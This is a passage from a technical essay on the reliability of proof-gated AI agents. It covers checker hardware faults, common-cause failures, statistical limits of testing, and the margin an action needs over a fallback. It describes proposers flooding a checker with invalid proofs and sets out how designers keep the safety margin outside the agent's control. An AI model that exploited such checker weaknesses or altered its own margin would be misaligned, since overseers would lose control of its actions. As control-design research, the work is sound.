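Suppose a is 10⁻⁶ and c is 10⁻⁵. With one check, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from defective cores. With two machines and a 1% common-cause share, it falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and c is the largest term. A third machine would then be a waste of money, and designers should look for faults they have left out.

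Two checkers could fail together because their processors share a design flaw or wear out at the same time, as Intel's desktop chips could. Redundant copies can also fail together because of the rule for choosing which one to use. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a 2005 Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in which two engines stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that rated itself healthier sent the commands. Both had faults, and the one rated healthier could not put its commands on the data bus. Another computer measured the fuel independently and could warn of a low level, but the warning system ignored it unless both control computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The aircraft had enough redundant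 equipment to prevent the emergency, but a mistaken way of judging a computer's health made that equipment useless.

### Why a long search makes an accepted proof less trustworthy

The chance that an accepted proof is invalid depends both on the chance that the checker accepts an invalid proof and on how many valid proofs there are to find.

Suppose a million agents each have their own machine and one proposed action. For 1,000 of the actions, the proposer has a valid proof. For the other 999,000, no valid proof exists, but each proposer submits a million invalid ones. If each proof is checked once, about 6 in 10,000 of these agents, or roughly 630, wrongly accept an invalid proof. The 1,000 agents with valid proofs accept them, so 39% of the roughly 1,630 accepted actions have no valid proof.

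If each proposer with an unprovable action had submitted only one invalid proof, about 0.001 agents would have been fooled on average, and only one accepted action in a million would be wrong. The checkers are equally reliable in both cases, but a long search creates many more chances for an error, and the agent sees only the result that passed the check.

Designers have more control over m than over q. If the agent considers at most 1,000 submissions per action, the chance of a false acceptance from a defective core falls from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. An honest proposer loses little, because it can run its own copy of the checker and submit only proofs that pass. The limit hinders it when its copy is faulty or when false rejections use up the allowance. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight computers, advises building systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody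 can determine accurately. A submission limit fits this advice, because a simple counter can enforce it even if q is unknown.

### How much testing can establish

The obvious way to measure q is to give the checker many invalid proofs and count how many it accepts. Suppose it accepts none of N. If the true chance per proof were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᴺ𐞥 when q is small. This falls below 5% when N·q exceeds about 3. So with 95% confidence,

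q < 3/N

To show that q is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, a tester would need to run 10¹⁴ checks without a false acceptance. At 0.1 seconds each, the checks would take more than 300,000 years on one core.

Screening a machine for defects is far more practical. If a defective machine accepts one invalid proof in a million, a test with three million invalid proofs will expose it 95% of the time and take about three and a half days. The tester plants a mistake in every proof, so the correct verdict is known in advance. If the chance of a defect was one in 1,000 before the test, a pass reduces it to about one in 20,000. That result becomes out of date as the chip ages, and it applies only to defects that show up under the test conditions. The same rule applies to actuators. If a relay opens and closes correctly 30,000 times, its chance of failure per operation is below 10⁻⁴, with 95% confidence.

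For soft errors, testers can measure each factor separately. Suppose a beam test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10,000 FIT, and 30,000 injected faults produce no false acceptance, which puts the share of harmful faults below 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. The product of the two limits is the 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the example. It can be too low only if at least one limit is wrong, so it holds with at least 90% confidence. Littlewood and Rushby quote this rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The tester still has to show that the injected faults resemble natural ones.

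Two papers from 1993 explain why testing whole systems cannot establish the reliability that aircraft require. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that should have a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one data set, the last bug that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

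They found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but can process one quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes 0.1 seconds, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A proof-gated agent that considers one proof a day might qualify. An agent that acts only once a day would still not qualify if its proposer submits a million proofs a day, because every submitted proof is an input.

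Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They calculate what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, but only about one chance in a thousand of another million. To expect a million after a test of 1,000, an observer must have expected close to a million before the test. For physical parts, experience with many similar parts can justify that expectation. Records from large fleets are therefore valuable for estimating the risk from defective cores, provided that the agent's chips have the same design and do similar work.

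### Independence between copies

Testing copies separately and multiplying their failure rates gets around these limits only if the copies fail independently. Butler and Finelli show how much depends on this assumption. Suppose three programs run once a second and vote, and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. The chance of a system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸ if they fail independently, but it could be anywhere from zero to about 1% if they don't.

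Testing can't easily show whether copies fail independently. Suppose each of two copies fails about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but the true rate might be once in ten million. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure at either rate. If the true rate were the higher one, a designer who assumed independence would underestimate it about a thousandfold.

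Independently written programs do fail together. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programs were good, with an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six of them passed all one million tests. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 tests with more than one failure.

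Some parts of the problem were harder than others. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers measured the angle at one of them and forgot that it can be either 0° or 180° when they do. This mistake made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37, all of which were among the 231.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying N-version programming again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. Versions written by the same model may well share its misunderstandings, so Knight and Leveson's question of whether versions fail independently also applies to checkers produced this way.

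Independence is a more reasonable assumption for hardware faults. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that processors fail independently if they have separate housings and power supplies, good shielding, and no electrical connection, though they add that nobody can prove or test this. They don't extend the assumption to hardware design errors. It also seems less safe for defective cores, because two chips of the same model may have a weakness in the same circuit, and a proof that stresses that circuit on one chip will stress it on the other.

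### A channel that may be perfect

Formal proof can avoid part of this problem. Littlewood and Rushby began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could claim it was free of mistakes, but the other is simple enough that it might be.

Call the complicated system A and the simple one B. The plant is in danger only if both fail to act when they should. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a given occasion, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one flaw that could ever make it fail. They assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

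P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

We can multiply p_A and p_B here, although we could not multiply two ordinary failure rates, because an occasion on which A fails may be a difficult one, which makes B more likely to fail too. Whether B has a flaw, however, doesn't depend on the occasion, so once p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A gives no further evidence about whether B is flawed.

In practice, assessors are unsure of both numbers, and a reason to doubt one may be a reason to doubt the other. For instance, the people who wrote the requirements may have misunderstood what the plant needs. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term C and assume that the system certainly fails if they are justified:

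P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for common-cause failures. With 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, the total, C + p_A × p_B, is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduced p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

The rule suits a proof-gated agent that needs the approval of two checkers, a conventional one and a verified one such as con-leche. For a long search, p_A should be the chance that the conventional checker accepts at least one of the m invalid proofs. Each extra checker adds its own false rejections. Littlewood and Rushby warn of the same problem at a power plant, where either system can shut down the reactor for no reason.

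They exclude hardware failures from the calculation, on the grounds that these are better understood and matter less than design mistakes. That was a common view in 2012, before researchers disclosed rowhammer or published detailed reports of defective cores. If hardware is included, no checker is perfect in their sense, because a soft error can make even flawless software accept an invalid proof.

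Part of the rule still holds because a manufacturing defect, like a software flaw, is either present or absent. Designers can therefore count a checker as imperfect if either its software or its chip has a flaw. If the chance of a software flaw is 10⁻⁴ and one chip in 1,000 is defective, then p_B, the chance that the checker is imperfect, is about 1.1 × 10⁻³. More work on the software proof would hardly change this figure, but a few days of testing the chip could greatly reduce it. Designers also need to add a small term for soft errors and to test the chip regularly, since it may become defective later.

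The two checkers must also run on different chips. If they share one, a false acceptance by the conventional checker is evidence that the chip is defective, and therefore that the verified checker is imperfect too. The two probabilities are then not independent, so they can't be multiplied.

### From a bound to a decision

Let ε be an upper limit on the combined chance of failure from the checker, the actuator and everything in c. The agent still has to decide how much better a proposed action must be than its fallback action to justify that risk.

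Fallenstein and Soares require a proof only that the action is at least as good as the fallback. On their scale from 0 to 1, let u be the expected utility of the action if the hardware works, and v that of the fallback. Suppose the chance of failure is at most ε whichever the agent chooses. In the worst case, a failure during the action leads to the worst possible outcome, with utility 0, and a failure during the fallback happens to lead to the best, with utility 1. The action is still at least as good if

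(1 − ε)u ≥ (1 − ε)v + ε

Subtracting (1 − ε)v from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε gives

u − v ≥ ε / (1 − ε)

So the agent should require a proof that the action beats the fallback by at least this margin. For ε = 6 × 10⁻⁴, the margin is about 0.0006. An action worth 0.9 would then pass if the fallback were worth 0.899, but not if it were worth 0.8995.

The worst case is often too pessimistic, since a broken computer will rarely make the fallback turn out very well. If designers can show that some failure has the same probability and the same consequences under both choices, they can leave it out of ε. This is why the breakdown term P′(\*) canceled in part of Fallenstein and Soares's proof. If the fallback is a spring that closes a valve and cannot fail, the action only has to satisfy (1 − ε)u ≥ v, which requires a slightly smaller gain.

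Once the checker has accepted a proof, ε must include the chance that this particular acceptance is wrong. In the million-agent example, that chance was 39%, which gives a margin of 0.63, and few actions are that much better than doing nothing. With a second machine and a 1% common-cause share, only about six of the accepted actions would be wrong, and the margin would fall to about 0.006.

The margin also assumes that 0 really is the worst that can happen. Suppose the model's worst outcome is that a robot drops a cup, but a failure could make its arm strike someone. If the utility of that is −L, the condition becomes

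u − v ≥ ε(1 + L) / (1 − ε)

For ε = 6 × 10⁻⁴ and L = 100, the margin is about 0.06. For L = 10,000 it is about 6, and no action can qualify, because u and v differ by at most 1. An action can qualify only if ε is at most 1/(L + 2). Rescaling utility so that the injury counts as 0 would not change the decision, because it would shrink every ordinary gain by the same factor.

If nobody can bound L, no margin is large enough. The designers must then either limit the harm itself, for example by using a motor too weak to injure anyone, or not let the agent control the machine.

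### Doubt about the estimate itself

A very small value of ε is only as good as the argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for a catastrophe and A for the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if argument A is sound. When that figure is very small, the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens can easily outweigh it. In the paper's example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Including those probabilities would raise the estimate for two independent machines from 10⁻¹² to about one in a million.

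*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to courts judging the safety of physics experiments, and mentions a speaker who put some probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one could realistically be confident enough in an argument to justify a number that small.

Ord and colleagues estimate from retractions of medical papers that at least one published argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw. They recommend examining an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. For a proof checker, the theory is the physics of chips, which is rarely in doubt. The model is the list of faults the designers considered, which in 2010 would probably have left out rowhammer. Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess. At that rate, an estimate that takes twenty calculations has about a 2% chance of containing a mistake.

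They also argue that such doubts don't make every estimate hopeless, because a second argument with different assumptions makes it less likely that both are flawed. A designer could calculate q from beam tests and fault injection, then compare the result with the number of false acceptances in a large fleet of checkers. Some doubt always remains, because no argument can fully account for its own possible flaws, so designers should add an allowance for it to c.

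The designers should calculate ε from outside evidence before the agent starts work, because an agent cannot certify its own processor. They can store the resulting margin outside the agent's control, perhaps in the circuit that passes commands to the actuator.

The agent may still learn something relevant to ε, such as a rise in corrected memory errors. It can safely be allowed to raise ε but not to lower it. If a fault makes it raise ε by mistake, it will refuse some good actions and take its fallback instead, which is acceptable wherever the fallback is safe. Lowering ε or moving the agent to new hardware would require new evidence from outside the agent's own computer.
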